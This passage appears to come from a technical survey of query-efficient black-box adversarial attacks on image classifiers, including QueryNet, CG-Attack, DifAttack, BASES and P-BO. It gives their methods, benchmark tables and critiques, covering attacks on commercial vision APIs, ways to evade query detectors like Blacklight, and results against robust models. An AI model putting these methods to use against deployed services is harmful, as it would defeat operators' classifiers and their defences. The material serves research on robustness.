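Here η is the perturbation, z₀ is the noise, φ denotes the network's weights, and μ and σ set the centre and spread of the noise. The network takes the image x as an input, so each image has its own distribution.

Feng and colleagues train the flow on surrogates so that the probability of a perturbation is proportional to exp(−λL), where L is the surrogate's loss and λ a constant. They draw random perturbations within the bound, measure their losses and fit the flow to the resulting probabilities, so they don't need to build thousands of adversarial examples.

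When attacking the victim, CG-Attack keeps φ fixed and uses queries to adjust only μ and σ, on the assumption that φ is similar across networks and the differences lie mostly in μ and σ. In untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it needed a median of one query against each of four victims. On ImageNet, with ε = 0.05, it averaged 77 to 210 queries, compared with 196 to 332 for TREMBA.

*DifAttack* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trains an autoencoder to split each image into an adversarial feature, which determines whether it fools a classifier, and a visual feature, which determines how it looks, and then to rebuild the image from the two. During training, Liu and colleagues pair each photograph with an adversarial version of it and swap their adversarial features. The image rebuilt from the photograph's visual feature and the adversarial version's adversarial feature should look like the photograph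 and fool all the surrogates. The image rebuilt from the other two features should look like the adversarial version and fool none of them.

DifAttack adds noise to the photograph, extracts the adversarial feature from the noisy version, combines it with the clean visual feature and queries the victim with the rebuilt image. NES then adjusts the noise. The autoencoder filters out changes that would alter the picture's appearance without affecting the classifier, but DifAttack doesn't shrink the search space as TREMBA does, because the noise has as many values as the image.

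In targeted attacks on ImageNet with three surrogates and ε = 12/255, DifAttack succeeded on 97% to 100% of images, averaging 1,901 to 3,201 queries. GFCS succeeded on 60% to 95%, averaging 3,274 to 6,359 queries. Removing the module that splits the features raised DifAttack's average in an untargeted attack on ResNet-18 from 156 queries to 2,324.

### When the surrogates share less with the victim

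In the main BASES test, the surrogate pool included at least one model from the same architecture family as each victim: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201 for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. The surrogates and victims were also all trained on the same ImageNet images.

Liu and colleagues reran BASES with three surrogates that all differed in design from the victim. Targeted success fell to 35.3% on ResNet-18, 26.7% on VGG-16, 15.4% on SqueezeNet and 12.5% on GoogLeNet, though untargeted success stayed between 82% and 96%. The surrogates still shared the victim's training data, so the fall must come from the smaller pool, the tighter perturbation bound and the lack of surrogates similar in design to the victim. Cai and colleagues had listed the need for a diverse ensemble as a limitation of their method.

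To test the effect of the training data, Feng and colleagues trained the surrogates on five of CIFAR-10's ten classes and the victims on the other five. The table gives the average number of queries for successful untargeted attacks in the usual setting and with this split.

| Victim | CG-Attack, shared data | CG-Attack, split | TREMBA, shared data | TREMBA, split | SignHunter, shared data | SignHunter, split |
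|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82 | 104 | 121 | 189 | 135 | 138 |
| DenseNet | 43 | 132 | 126 | 175 | 214 | 150 |
| VGG | 56 | 137 | 126 | 226 | 244 | 166 |
| PyramidNet | 30 | 110 | 82 | 168 | 162 | 144 |

SignHunter uses no surrogate, so its columns show how hard the victims themselves are to attack. Those trained on half the classes were slightly easier on the whole. TREMBA needed fewer queries than SignHunter on all four victims when it shared their training data and more on all four when it didn't. CG-Attack still needed fewer queries than SignHunter without shared data, but its saving shrank from 40–81% to 12–25%. Its success rate stayed above 98%, while its number of queries rose by a factor of up to 3.6, so Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the differences in data don't significantly degrade their attack holds for success rate but not for queries.

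Some attacks can't run when the surrogate's classes differ from the target's. Liu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-100 classifiers with surrogates trained on CIFAR-10, after removing the classes that overlapped. BASES, GFCS and P-RGF couldn't run because they need the surrogate's loss for the image's own class, which no surrogate had. DifAttack still worked because it needs the surrogates only while it trains its autoencoder. It averaged 39 to 386 queries in untargeted attacks, compared with 121 to 704 for SignHunter. Its advantage was smaller in targeted attacks, where it averaged 1,382 to 2,980 queries and SignHunter averaged 2,076 to 4,013.

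Transfer attacks face the same problem. Inkawhich and colleagues found that their multi-layer attack still beat its competitors by similar margins when the surrogate and the victim shared no training data, or when one had 985 classes that the other lacked.

These methods also do worse against newer architectures. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, retested several of them with only 100 queries per image. Against ResNet-50, CG-Attack succeeded on 44.0% of images and DifAttack on 46.7%. Against five newer networks, including two transformers, their success rates were 13% to 22% and 17% to 26%, respectively. MCG, which extends CG-Attack by learning how to adapt quickly to a new victim, fell from 82.6% to between 21% and 49%. Liu and colleagues designed DifAttack for up to 10,000 queries, so the 100-query limit explains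 some of its low scores, but not the drop from ResNet-50 to the newer networks.

Attackers know least about the training data when they target commercial services. For untargeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision, Huang and Zhang report 90% success with an average of 8 queries for TREMBA, on only ten images. Cai and colleagues report 91% with 2.9 queries for BASES, on 100 images. Both counted any change of the top label as a success, even a change to a closely related label. On Imagga, an image-tagging service, Feng and colleagues report 85% success with 75.7 queries for CG-Attack on 20 images, and Liu and colleagues report 90% with 90.8 queries for DifAttack.

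The two Imagga averages are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues report 139.2 queries for CG-Attack, almost exactly what Feng and colleagues' figures give if each failure counts as the full 500 queries. DifAttack needed fewer queries than CG-Attack when failures are counted this way.

### Searching inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Because the model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, an attacker can use it to search among natural-looking images instead of among perturbations within a fixed bound. Earlier attacks of this kind mostly followed a surrogate's gradients and sent the finished image to the victim.

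*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* uses the victim's scores instead of a surrogate. The attack partly turns the photograph into noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in five steps. Before the first step and at each of the five steps, a query attack such as NES or Square Attack adjusts the model's compressed version of the image with up to 120 queries, for a maximum of 720 per image. The remaining steps smooth each change into the picture.

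On 11 ImageNet classifiers, the best version left an average accuracy of 12.1%, while the strongest transfer attack on a diffusion model left 17.7%. The best version's images were also closer to ordinary ones, with an FID of 59.6 compared with 72.0 (FID is a statistical distance, and lower is better). The transfer attack used no queries, so part of the improvement comes from the best version's 720 queries. The best version used a relative of NES that changes the whole compressed image at once. Square Attack left 24.1%, so its advantage on pixels did not carry over to the compressed image.

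The diffusion model can also steer its denoising towards the wrong class that the victim currently ranks highest, which takes one extra query per step to identify. This lowered the average accuracy to 6.1% but raised FID to 67.4, because features of the other class appeared in the image. Steering does little without the query attack. On ResNet-50, with 60 queries per step, the query attack alone left 20.8% accuracy, steering alone left 85.2%, and the two together left 14.2%.

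## QueryNet: choosing each query from a pool of attackers

TREMBA, BASES and CG-Attack all need trained surrogates before the first query. QueryNet, by Chen and colleagues, starts with untrained surrogates and trains them on the victim's outputs during the attack. It also takes candidate images from several attackers at once, only some of which use the surrogates. The surrogates then predict which candidate is most worth a query. When the surrogates stop being useful, QueryNet continues as an ordinary Square Attack.

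### Two kinds of similarity

A surrogate has high gradient similarity to the victim if the two models' gradients point in similar directions. Adversarial examples built on such a surrogate tend to fool the victim. A surrogate has high prediction similarity if it returns similar outputs to the victim for the same images. Chen and colleagues measure gradient similarity by how often a surrogate's adversarial examples transfer, and prediction similarity by how often the two models' predictions agree.

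A surrogate can agree with its target on most labels without producing attacks that transfer well, and the reverse also happens. Two networks trained on the same photographs give the same label to most pictures, yet a simple transfer attack from one often fails on the other. DaST, which trains a surrogate without any natural images, produces adversarial examples that transfer well, but its surrogate classifies poorly.

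P-RGF, GFCS and most other hybrid attacks use only the surrogate's gradients. If the surrogate's predictions are similar to the victim's, an attacker can also test candidates on the surrogate and discard the poor ones without querying the victim. Suppose each of four candidates independently has a 30% chance of lowering the victim's loss. If the surrogate's predictions always identified a successful candidate when there was one, the chance that a single query succeeds would rise from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

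An earlier attack also used prediction similarity to replace queries. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2021) starts from Bandits, which compares two altered copies of the image at each step. For the first ten steps, the attack sends both copies to the victim and fine-tunes a local network, the Simulator, on the victim's outputs. After that, only one step in five queries the victim, and the rest use the Simulator.

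Ma and colleagues pretrained the Simulator on recorded Bandits attacks against other networks so that it would adapt quickly to a new victim. This took 72 hours on one graphics card. On a CIFAR-10 PyramidNet, with an ℓ2 bound of 4.6, Bandits needed 151 queries on average and the full attack needed 92. Replacing the Simulator with an untrained network raised this to 105. Most of the saving therefore came from reusing the victim's outputs for a single image rather than from the pretraining.

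### One round of the attack

QueryNet attacks a large batch of images together. It first queries the victim on the batch and trains three surrogates on the answers. Then, in each round, it does the following for every image that it hasn't yet broken:

1. Build one candidate with each attacker in the current pool.
2. Score every candidate on all the surrogates and pick the one with the lowest weighted loss.
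3. Send that candidate to the victim, and keep it if the victim's margin loss is lower than the best so far for this image.
4. Store the candidate with the victim's answer.

At the end of the round, QueryNet retrains the surrogates on the stored answers and updates the weights. It uses one query per image per round, however many candidates the pool produces.

The attackers that use surrogates take a single FGSM step. For surrogate S_i and an ℓ∞ bound, the candidate is

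x_i = Π(x − 2ε · sign(∇ₓ L(S_i(x), y))),

where x is the best image so far, L is the margin loss and Π clips the result back into the allowed range. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would raise the margin loss instead of lowering it.) With a step of 2ε, every colour value with a nonzero gradient ends up at one end of its allowed range. The candidate therefore keeps nothing of the current perturbation, which affects it only through the point where the attack computes the gradient. A candidate from Square Attack keeps everything outside one square. The pool thus offers a choice between replacing the whole perturbation and changing one part of it.

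Chen and colleagues also tried projected gradient descent and other multi-step attacks on the surrogates, but found them less efficient than a single FGSM step. This is consistent with I-FGSM's weaker results as a transfer attack.

### The selection rule and the weights

For each image, QueryNet sends the candidate from the attacker

a = argmin_i Σ_j w_j · L(S_j(x_i), y),

where i runs over the attackers, j runs over the surrogates and w_j is the weight of surrogate S_j. The table works through an invented case with three surrogates, A, B and C, whose weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5.

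| Candidate from | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on A | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.16 |
| FGSM on B | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| FGSM on C | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.04 |
| Square+ | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.24 |

Each FGSM candidate easily fools the surrogate it came from, but not the other two. The candidate from Square+, a variant of Square Attack, does moderately well on all three and has the lowest sum, so QueryNet sends it.

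All the surrogates start with a weight of 1. After each round, the weight of attacker i becomes

w_i = (chosen candidates from attacker i that lowered the victim's loss) / (all chosen candidates from attacker i).

If QueryNet chose surrogate A's candidate for 4,000 images and the victim's loss fell on 3,000 of them, A's weight is 0.75. A surrogate whose candidates QueryNet never chose gets a weight of 0, so QueryNet then ignores its scores.

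This weight measures how good a surrogate's own adversarial examples are, which depends on gradient similarity, but the selection rule uses it to decide how far to trust the surrogate's scores, which depends on prediction similarity. Chen and colleagues stress that the two similarities can differ, so a weight based on how well each surrogate had predicted the victim's loss seems more suitable. They don't compare the two weights.

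### Retraining the surrogates and their architecture

The surrogates learn to copy the victim's outputs. Training minimizes the squared difference

Σ_j ‖S_j(x) − V(x)‖²

over the stored queries, where V(x) is the victim's output for the image x. QueryNet uses neither the victim's training data nor pretrained networks in its standard form.

QueryNet also uses neural architecture search to change the surrogates' design. The search method, PC-DARTS, starts with a network in which each connection is a mixture of possible operations, such as convolutions and pooling, and learns how much each operation should contribute. QueryNet uses one part of the stored queries to fit the network's parameters and another part to fit the mixture. To keep the surrogates different, Chen and colleagues gave them 6, 8 and 10 layers on CIFAR-10 and 3, 4 and 5 on MNIST.

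The first training run uses up to 1,500 small batches, and later rounds use at most 100 if the loss is slow to fall. On an MNIST victim, both the agreement between predictions and the transfer rate rose quickly over the first few rounds.

### Square+ and its Lipschitz test

Square Attack forgets its failed queries. Square+ uses them to reject some squares before proposing them, with a test that comes from general optimization. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, considered how to find the maximum of an unknown function f with few evaluations when its value can't change by more than k per unit of distance. The number k is called the Lipschitz constant. Under this assumption, every past evaluation at a point X_i limits the value at a new point x:

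f(x) ≤ f(X_i) + k · ‖x − X_i‖.

The LIPO algorithm draws random points and evaluates the function at a point only if every such limit is at least as high as the best value so far. A point that fails this test can't be the maximum, so LIPO can safely skip it.

An attack looks for a low loss, so the test works the other way round. Before Square+ proposes an image x, it checks whether x could be much better than the best image so far, given the past queries q_i for the same photograph:

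L(q_i) − k̂ · ‖x − q_i‖₂ ≤ β · L_min, with k̂ = max_{i≠j} |L(q_i) − L(q_j)| / ‖q_i − q_j‖₂.

Here L is the victim's margin loss and L_min is its lowest value so far. The estimate k̂ is the steepest slope between any two past queries. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.7, so a square passes only if it could lower the loss by at least 30%. If it fails, Square+ tries another position, up to 50 times, without querying the victim. (The printed formula has the highest past loss in place of L(q_i), which makes the test stricter.)

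Suppose the best image so far has a loss of 0.40 and the steepest observed slope is 0.05. A new candidate passes the comparison with that image if 0.40 − 0.05 · d ≤ 0.28, so it must be at a distance d of at least 2.4. With ε = 16/255, flipping one colour value from one end of its range to the other moves it by 0.125, so the candidate has to flip about 366 values, roughly an 11 × 11 square across all three channels. This comparison only requires a minimum amount of change, so once the squares have shrunk to a few pixels, perhaps no position will pass.

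There is also a theoretical reason to expect little from the test. In *LIPO+*, Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) give a computer-checked proof that LIPO rejects almost nothing in spaces with many dimensions. For one example function, the probability that a single past evaluation rules out a random point is at most 0.78 in two dimensions, 0.16 in five, 0.002 in ten and about 10⁻²⁸ in fifty, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

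The proof assumes that the algorithm is given k and draws points uniformly from the whole space. Square+ instead draws its candidates close to the current image and estimates k as the steepest slope found so far, which can't exceed k and may be much smaller. Both differences make Square+ reject more squares than LIPO would, but an estimate that is too small can also make it reject good ones.

### When the pool changes

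QueryNet uses the same success rates to decide which attackers belong in the pool. Square+ and Square Attack start with weights of 0, so the surrogates come first:

- The surrogates and Square+ propose candidates as long as the best surrogate has a higher weight than Square+.
- Square+ and Square Attack take over once Square+ has a higher weight than every surrogate.
- Square Attack continues alone once its weight is the highest of all.

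(In the paper, the condition for the middle stage also requires Square Attack's weight to be higher than that of Square+. That would make the middle stage a special case of the last one, so the inequality is probably the wrong way round.)

Chen and colleagues plot which attackers supplied the candidates during one attack on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet28 with an ℓ2 bound of 3. The surrogates and Square+ supplied them up to round 4, Square+ and Square Attack from round 4 to round 7, and Square Attack alone after that. QueryNet also stops training the surrogates once there is only one candidate per image, because it no longer has to choose between candidates. All the learning in this attack therefore happened within about seven queries per image.

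The surrogates probably lose their advantage quickly because the remaining images are those their candidates have failed to break. An FGSM candidate depends only on the signs of the gradient, and another round of training may not change many of those signs. Square Attack can keep producing new candidates until the budget runs out.

### Results against Square Attack

Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 11 victim models, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. For two of the victims, commercial models on Baidu's EasyDL platform, they knew only the outputs. They attacked the full test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 (10,000 images each) and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. All queries were 8-bit images, the format that had greatly weakened LeBA.

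The ℓ∞ bounds were 0.3 for MNIST, 16/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. The ℓ2 bounds were 3 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks.

| Victim | Square Attack, ℓ∞ | QueryNet, ℓ∞ | Square Attack, ℓ2 | QueryNet, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, WideResNet10 | 50.2 | 3.9 | 192.0 | 5.3 |
| MNIST, ResNet | 13.9 | 7.6 | 411.7 | 18.6 |
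| MNIST, DenseNet40 | 46.2 | 5.0 | 184.3 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet28 | 53.1 | 16.0 | 70.0 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10, GDAS | 15.6 | 5.0 | 40.4 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet272 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 106.2 | 24.3 |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 132.1 | 123.0 | 528.7 | 518.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101 | 82.3 | 79.8 | 630.6 | 481.8 |
| ImageNet, MNASNet | 26.8 | 24.0 | 442.8 | 280.1 |
| EasyDL, MNIST | 3.4 | 2.4 | 31.6 | 21.5 |
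| EasyDL, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 16.0 | 28.1 | 14.4 |

Chen and colleagues say that QueryNet reduces queries by about an order of magnitude on average. The MNIST results support this. QueryNet needed 13 to 36 times fewer queries than Square Attack in four of the six tests and nine times fewer in a fifth. It also fooled the victim on more images. On the WideResNet10 with the ℓ∞ bound, the victim still classified 5.1% of images correctly after Square Attack and 0.1% after QueryNet.

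QueryNet cut the number of queries by a factor of two to seven on CIFAR-10, and by a factor of two at most on the commercial models. On ImageNet, it saved 3% to 10% of the queries under the ℓ∞ bound and 2% to 37% under the ℓ2 bound. Those results also contradict the paper's claim that QueryNet saves 45% to 97% of Square Attack's queries.

ImageNet was the hardest test for surrogates that learn only from queries, because nearly everything that makes QueryNet efficient on small images was missing. Chen and colleagues had 1,000 pictures to learn from, one per class, compared with about 1,000 per class on MNIST. Architecture search on large images also takes so much computation that they trained the ImageNet surrogates once and never updated them.

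With three pretrained networks as surrogates instead, QueryNet's average on Inception v3 fell to 74.7 queries under the ℓ∞ bound and 263.5 under the ℓ2 bound. The medians were 3 and 4, compared with 11 and 120 for Square Attack. However, pretrained surrogates can also produce good candidates for a plain transfer attack. The comparison doesn't include a transfer attack followed by Square Attack, which would show how much the pool and the selection rule add.

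### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues added the parts of QueryNet to Square Attack one at a time, with a CIFAR-10 WideResNet28 as the victim. They first added three trainable surrogates of standard design to build and score candidates, then added Square+, and finally replaced the standard surrogates with ones from architecture search. The table gives the average number of queries.

| Bound | Square Attack | With surrogates | With Square+ too | Full QueryNet |
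|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 1,372 | 1,300 | 1,292 | 1,103 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 365.6 | 336.0 | 323.5 | 210.0 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 53.1 | 35.3 | 33.6 | 16.0 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 807.5 | 778.6 | 762.0 | 554.2 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 194.6 | 168.2 | 155.8 | 26.8 |
| ℓ2, 3 | 70.0 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 9.5 |

At 16/255, the full attack saves 37 queries per image. The standard surrogates account for about 18 of them, architecture search for nearly 18, and Square+ for fewer than 2. Square+ saves between 1% and 7% of queries in every row of the table, which fits the theoretical doubts about its test.

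Architecture search makes the largest difference in nearly every row, but the test doesn't show that the search itself is the reason. The standard surrogates were DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 and ResNet-50, large networks designed for ImageNet, while the searched ones had only 6 to 10 layers. Small networks may learn faster from a few tens of thousands of 32 × 32 images. A comparison with small networks of fixed design would show whether the search or the smaller size explains the difference.

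QueryNet helps less as the bound gets tighter, saving 70% of the queries at 16/255 but only 20% at 4/255, where each image takes more than 1,000 queries. If the attack switches to Square Attack as early at 4/255 as it does in the plotted example, plain random search makes nearly all of those queries, and the surrogates can only provide a better starting point.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of surrogates, again on the WideResNet28. They repeated each attack five times and recorded the GPU time for the whole test set.

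| Surrogates | Queries, ℓ∞ 16/255 | GPU hours | Queries, ℓ2 3 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.85 ± 0.59 | 0.8 | 12.65 ± 0.29 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 14.61 ± 0.29 | 2.3 | 8.76 ± 0.25 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 13.29 ± 0.13 | 8.9 | 7.56 ± 0.22 | 15.7 |

With a single surrogate, QueryNet averages 16.85 queries for ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 53.1 for Square Attack. Its pool starts with one FGSM attacker and Square+, and the surrogate has to score its own candidate. Using three surrogates instead of one saves another 13% of queries. Using five instead of three saves 9% more but takes nearly four times as much computing.

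Whether the extra surrogates save money depends on the price of queries. The victim classifies about 9,600 of the 10,000 test images correctly, so going from three surrogates to five saves about 12,700 queries in total. At Google Cloud's price of $4.50 per 1,000 queries, that is $57. The two extra surrogates take 6.6 more GPU hours, so they save money only if a GPU hour costs less than about $8.60. Going from one surrogate to three saves about 21,500 queries, or $97, and takes 1.5 more GPU hours.

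On the same network at 8/255, the whole attack took 3.9 GPU hours, or 1.4 seconds per image. Chen, Huang and colleagues ask for four graphics cards to run the published *QueryNet* code, which includes surrogates already trained on queries from earlier runs. They say that deleting the surrogate files only makes the attack slower. If the files are kept, the query count leaves out the earlier queries used to train the surrogates.

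### One image or ten thousand

QueryNet's average query count depends on the number of images under attack, because its surrogates learn from the target's answers for all of them. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet28, QueryNet needs about 95,000 queries for 10,000 images, or 9.5 per image, while Square Attack would need about 700,000. At the same price per query, an attacker who wants to change all 10,000 images would pay about $430 instead of $3,150.

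An attacker with one image doesn't have this supply of answers to train on. In the first round, QueryNet trains its surrogates on about 1,000 images per class. With 100 images it would have ten per class, and with one image it would have no examples of the other classes. Square Attack breaks an average image with 70 queries, which cost about 32 cents. Nobody would send 95,000 queries about other images to reduce those 70 queries to 9.5. Chen and colleagues don't report how the average number of queries changes with the number of images, so it isn't known how many images an attacker needs before QueryNet beats Square Attack.

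The QueryNet paper argues that the average number of queries per image is still the right measure because it shows how well an attack avoids detectors such as Blacklight. On this view, sending two or three versions of each of thousands of pictures looks more like normal use. The argument holds for the easy images, since the median on the WideResNet28 was 2 queries, about as few as Blacklight needed to flag an attack. But an image that is still unbroken when Square Attack takes over has already gone through about seven similar queries, and more follow. A seller who limits the total number of queries per account would also notice 95,000 queries, however different the pictures are.

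Krone and colleagues' attack, RIBA, learns from one image alone. It starts with five random perturbations and trains a very small network, with one hidden layer of six units, to predict how well any perturbation of that image will work. Before each new query, it updates a generator of perturbations many times against the network's predictions. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a bound of 8/255, RIBA averaged 107 queries and Square Attack 147, and both succeeded on every image. The 27% saving may be somewhat overstated, since Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings on a network of the same design.

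An attacker with one image can do much better with a pretrained surrogate. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, introduced an attack called P-BO that uses the surrogate's outputs as a first guess at the victim's. It predicts the victim's loss at a new image x as

μ(x) = λ · f′(x) + c(x),

where f′ is the surrogate's loss and c is a correction for the errors that the surrogate made on past queries. The correction is strongest near those queries. P-BO sends the image with the highest sum of predicted loss and uncertainty. (The attack raises its loss, so high values are good.) After each answer, it re-estimates λ, the weight of the surrogate, from all the queries so far.

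On three CIFAR-10 victims, with a bound of 8/255 and a budget of 1,000 queries, P-BO succeeded on every image and averaged 14 to 19 queries. Square Attack succeeded on 94% to 95% of images and averaged 197 to 216. P-BO treats each image separately, so it is as efficient on one image as on many. However, its surrogate was a large network trained on the same data as the victims. The median was 11 queries, and the first ten were random ones to start the model, so at least half of the images were broken by the first query that used the surrogate. A plain transfer attack might have broken many of them with one query.

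Surrogates were less useful on ImageNet. On Inception v3, with a bound of 8/255, P-BO succeeded on 91.4% of images with an average of 115 queries, or on 94.4% with 81 queries when it searched a coarser grid. Square Attack succeeded on 76.8% with 194 queries. The weight λ settled at about 0.8 on CIFAR-10 by the fifth step but only about 0.4 on ImageNet, which suggests that ImageNet models resemble one another less. With λ fixed at 1, so that the attack relied fully on the surrogate, its success rate fell to 60.8%, compared with 89.2% for the same method without a surrogate. This may also help explain QueryNet's weak results on ImageNet, along with the shortage of training images.

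### Users who pool their queries

Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, study users who share their queries to build a common surrogate, called a proxy. Unlike the usual attacker, these users want small changes that make the classifier give the right answer, because it works badly for the kind of pictures they submit. The paper's example is a photo-sharing site that keeps mislabelling some people's pictures.

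The group works as follows:

1. Each member sends some public images to the classifier and adds the returned scores to a shared collection.
2. The group trains five proxies on this collection and averages their outputs.
3. For each badly served class, it uses the proxies' gradients to compute one perturbation that pushes any image of that class towards its correct label.
4. Members add the perturbation for the right class to their own images before submitting them.

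Only the first step requires extra queries, and users who contributed nothing can also use the finished perturbations. QueryNet learns from queries on the images it attacks and keeps querying each one until it succeeds, whereas the group learns from unrelated images and then does not query the pictures it wants to correct.

Bhange and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images from the ten classes that a CIFAR-100 classifier handled worst, and compared it with 1,000 users who each attack alone. In the first comparison, the lone users ran SimBA with up to 700 queries each. They used 574,971 queries in total, 308 times as many as the group needed for at least the same accuracy.

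They then repeated the comparison with a targeted version of Square Attack that aims at the correct class. The table gives the accuracy on the 1,000 images and the total number of queries.

| Limit per user | Accuracy, alone | Queries, alone | Accuracy, group | Queries, group | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.4% | 74,332 | 81.7% | 8,286 | 83 |
| 200 | 81.1% | 132,449 | 82.9% | 10,893 | 55 |
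| 500 | 84.4% | 271,247 | 83.3% | 18,600 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 87.4% | 442,552 | 83.0% | 22,000 | 22 |

The last column is the number of members needed to supply the group's queries if each used the full limit. Compared with Square Attack, the group's advantage shrinks from a factor of up to 308 to between 9 and 15 for limits of up to 500. The group needed at least 37 members with Square Attack, while three to six were enough with SimBA. Most of the larger factor thus came from a weak baseline. This test used the margin loss, and Square Attack might do better still with the cross-entropy loss that Andriushchenko and colleagues used for targeted attacks.

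Joining the group saves a member queries only if the group is large enough. With a limit of 500 queries, a lone user of Square Attack sent 271 on average, because many images needed far fewer. The group's 18,600 queries come to fewer than 271 per person once the group has 69 members. If all 1,000 users contributed, each would send about 19.

The group can't match a patient individual, however. Its accuracy stops at about 83%, even when it uses all the public images available, because one perturbation has to work for every picture in a class. Lone users reach 93.7% when each may send 10,000 queries. (At a limit of 500 they are already slightly ahead, though the gap is smaller than the variation between runs.)

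The test also favoured the group because the proxies had the same architecture as the classifier, and the public images came from the same collection as its training data, although the two sets didn't overlap. However, in separate tests, small proxies worked nearly as well against larger classifiers of a different design. Members also need to know the correct class of their picture to choose a perturbation, and the perturbations may stop working when the company replaces its model.

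The proxies matched the classifier's predictions on at most about 42% of CIFAR-100 images, but perturbations built from their gradients brought the classifier to 83% accuracy on the worst classes. The gradients only had to be useful near a few classes for this. QueryNet's surrogates have a harder task, because they also have to rank several candidates for the same image.

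## The attacks against robust and defended models

Most of the query counts so far are for models that were trained normally, returned their true scores and answered any number of similar queries. A classifier's operator can change these conditions by training the model adversarially, altering the scores it returns, or limiting how often one account can submit nearly identical images.

### Adversarially trained victims

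*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, first posted in December 2024 and since revised) tested untargeted transfer, query and hybrid attacks on defended ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard. The tests used 5,000 images and ε = 4/255, less than a third of the commonly used 0.05. Square Attack could make 1,000 queries per image, TREMBA up to about 4,000 and BASES about 40. BASES used ten surrogates and updated their weights over 20 rounds. All the surrogates in this first test had standard training.

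The table gives success rates against an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and a Swin-L transformer built with adversarial training, heavy data augmentation and pretraining. The last row is for AutoAttack, which uses the model's gradients, and shows how many images have at least one adversarial example.

| Attack | Type | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 | Robust Swin-L |
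|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | transfer | 57.8% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| DI-FGSM (input variation) | transfer | 71.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| BASES | hybrid | 81.1% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| TREMBA | hybrid | 89.6% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square Attack | query | 79.0% | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack | white-box | – | 43.8% | 26.0% |

(The 79.0% is uncertain. One passage gives it as the rate on the ordinary network, but another links a figure of 79% to ε = 16/255 and a doubled query budget.)

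BASES and TREMBA beat Square Attack on the ordinary network but fell far behind it on the robust ones. Even so, Square Attack found only about a third of the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. On Swin-L, it succeeded on 9% of the images and used all 1,000 queries without success on the rest. A better schedule would close little of the gap with AutoAttack, since Meta Square Attack gained only about four percentage points on robust CIFAR-10 models.

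Larger budgets helped little at this bound. TREMBA's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 rose to 5.2% with four times as many search steps, while BASES stayed below 3% with four times as many gradient steps per candidate. At ε = 16/255, TREMBA reached 32.7%, or 37.8% with twice the queries, and BASES reached about 14% with either budget.

The training recipe mattered more than the size of the network. Four models trained with the same recipe as Swin-L, ranging from 88 to 198 million parameters, all had Square Attack success rates between 8.6% and 8.9%. Among plain adversarially trained ResNets, the rate fell from 20.6% on the smallest to 15.1% on the largest.

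### What robust surrogates change

Adversarial training makes a model ignore faint patterns that ordinary networks use to identify a class. A perturbation built on an ordinary surrogate consists largely of such patterns, so it has little effect on the robust victim model.

On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust victims also agreed better with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the two robust networks differed in size and architecture. An attacker can therefore do better by using robust surrogates, which can be downloaded from the leaderboard that ranks defended models.

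*RobustBlack* next tested the momentum attack with either an ordinary or a robust WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate. The robust ensemble for BASES also included a robust Swin-B.

| Victim | Momentum, ordinary surrogate | Momentum, robust surrogate | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 16.0% | 81.1% | 17.9% | 79.0% |
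| Robust ResNet-18 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 12.0% | 20.6% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.6% | 9.7% | 1.2% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 12.6% | 8.7% |

On the two strongest victims, one transferred image did about as well as 1,000 queries of Square Attack, and BASES did better than both. Part of BASES's lead may come from the Swin-B surrogate, since the same group trained it and these two victims with the same recipe. Square Attack was still well ahead on the weaker ResNet-18.

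Robust surrogates lowered success against ordinary victims by an average of 35 percentage points across the attacks. This agrees with Fenaux and colleagues' finding at the same bound, but not with Awad and colleagues' result at 16/255. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim was trained can easily choose the wrong surrogate.

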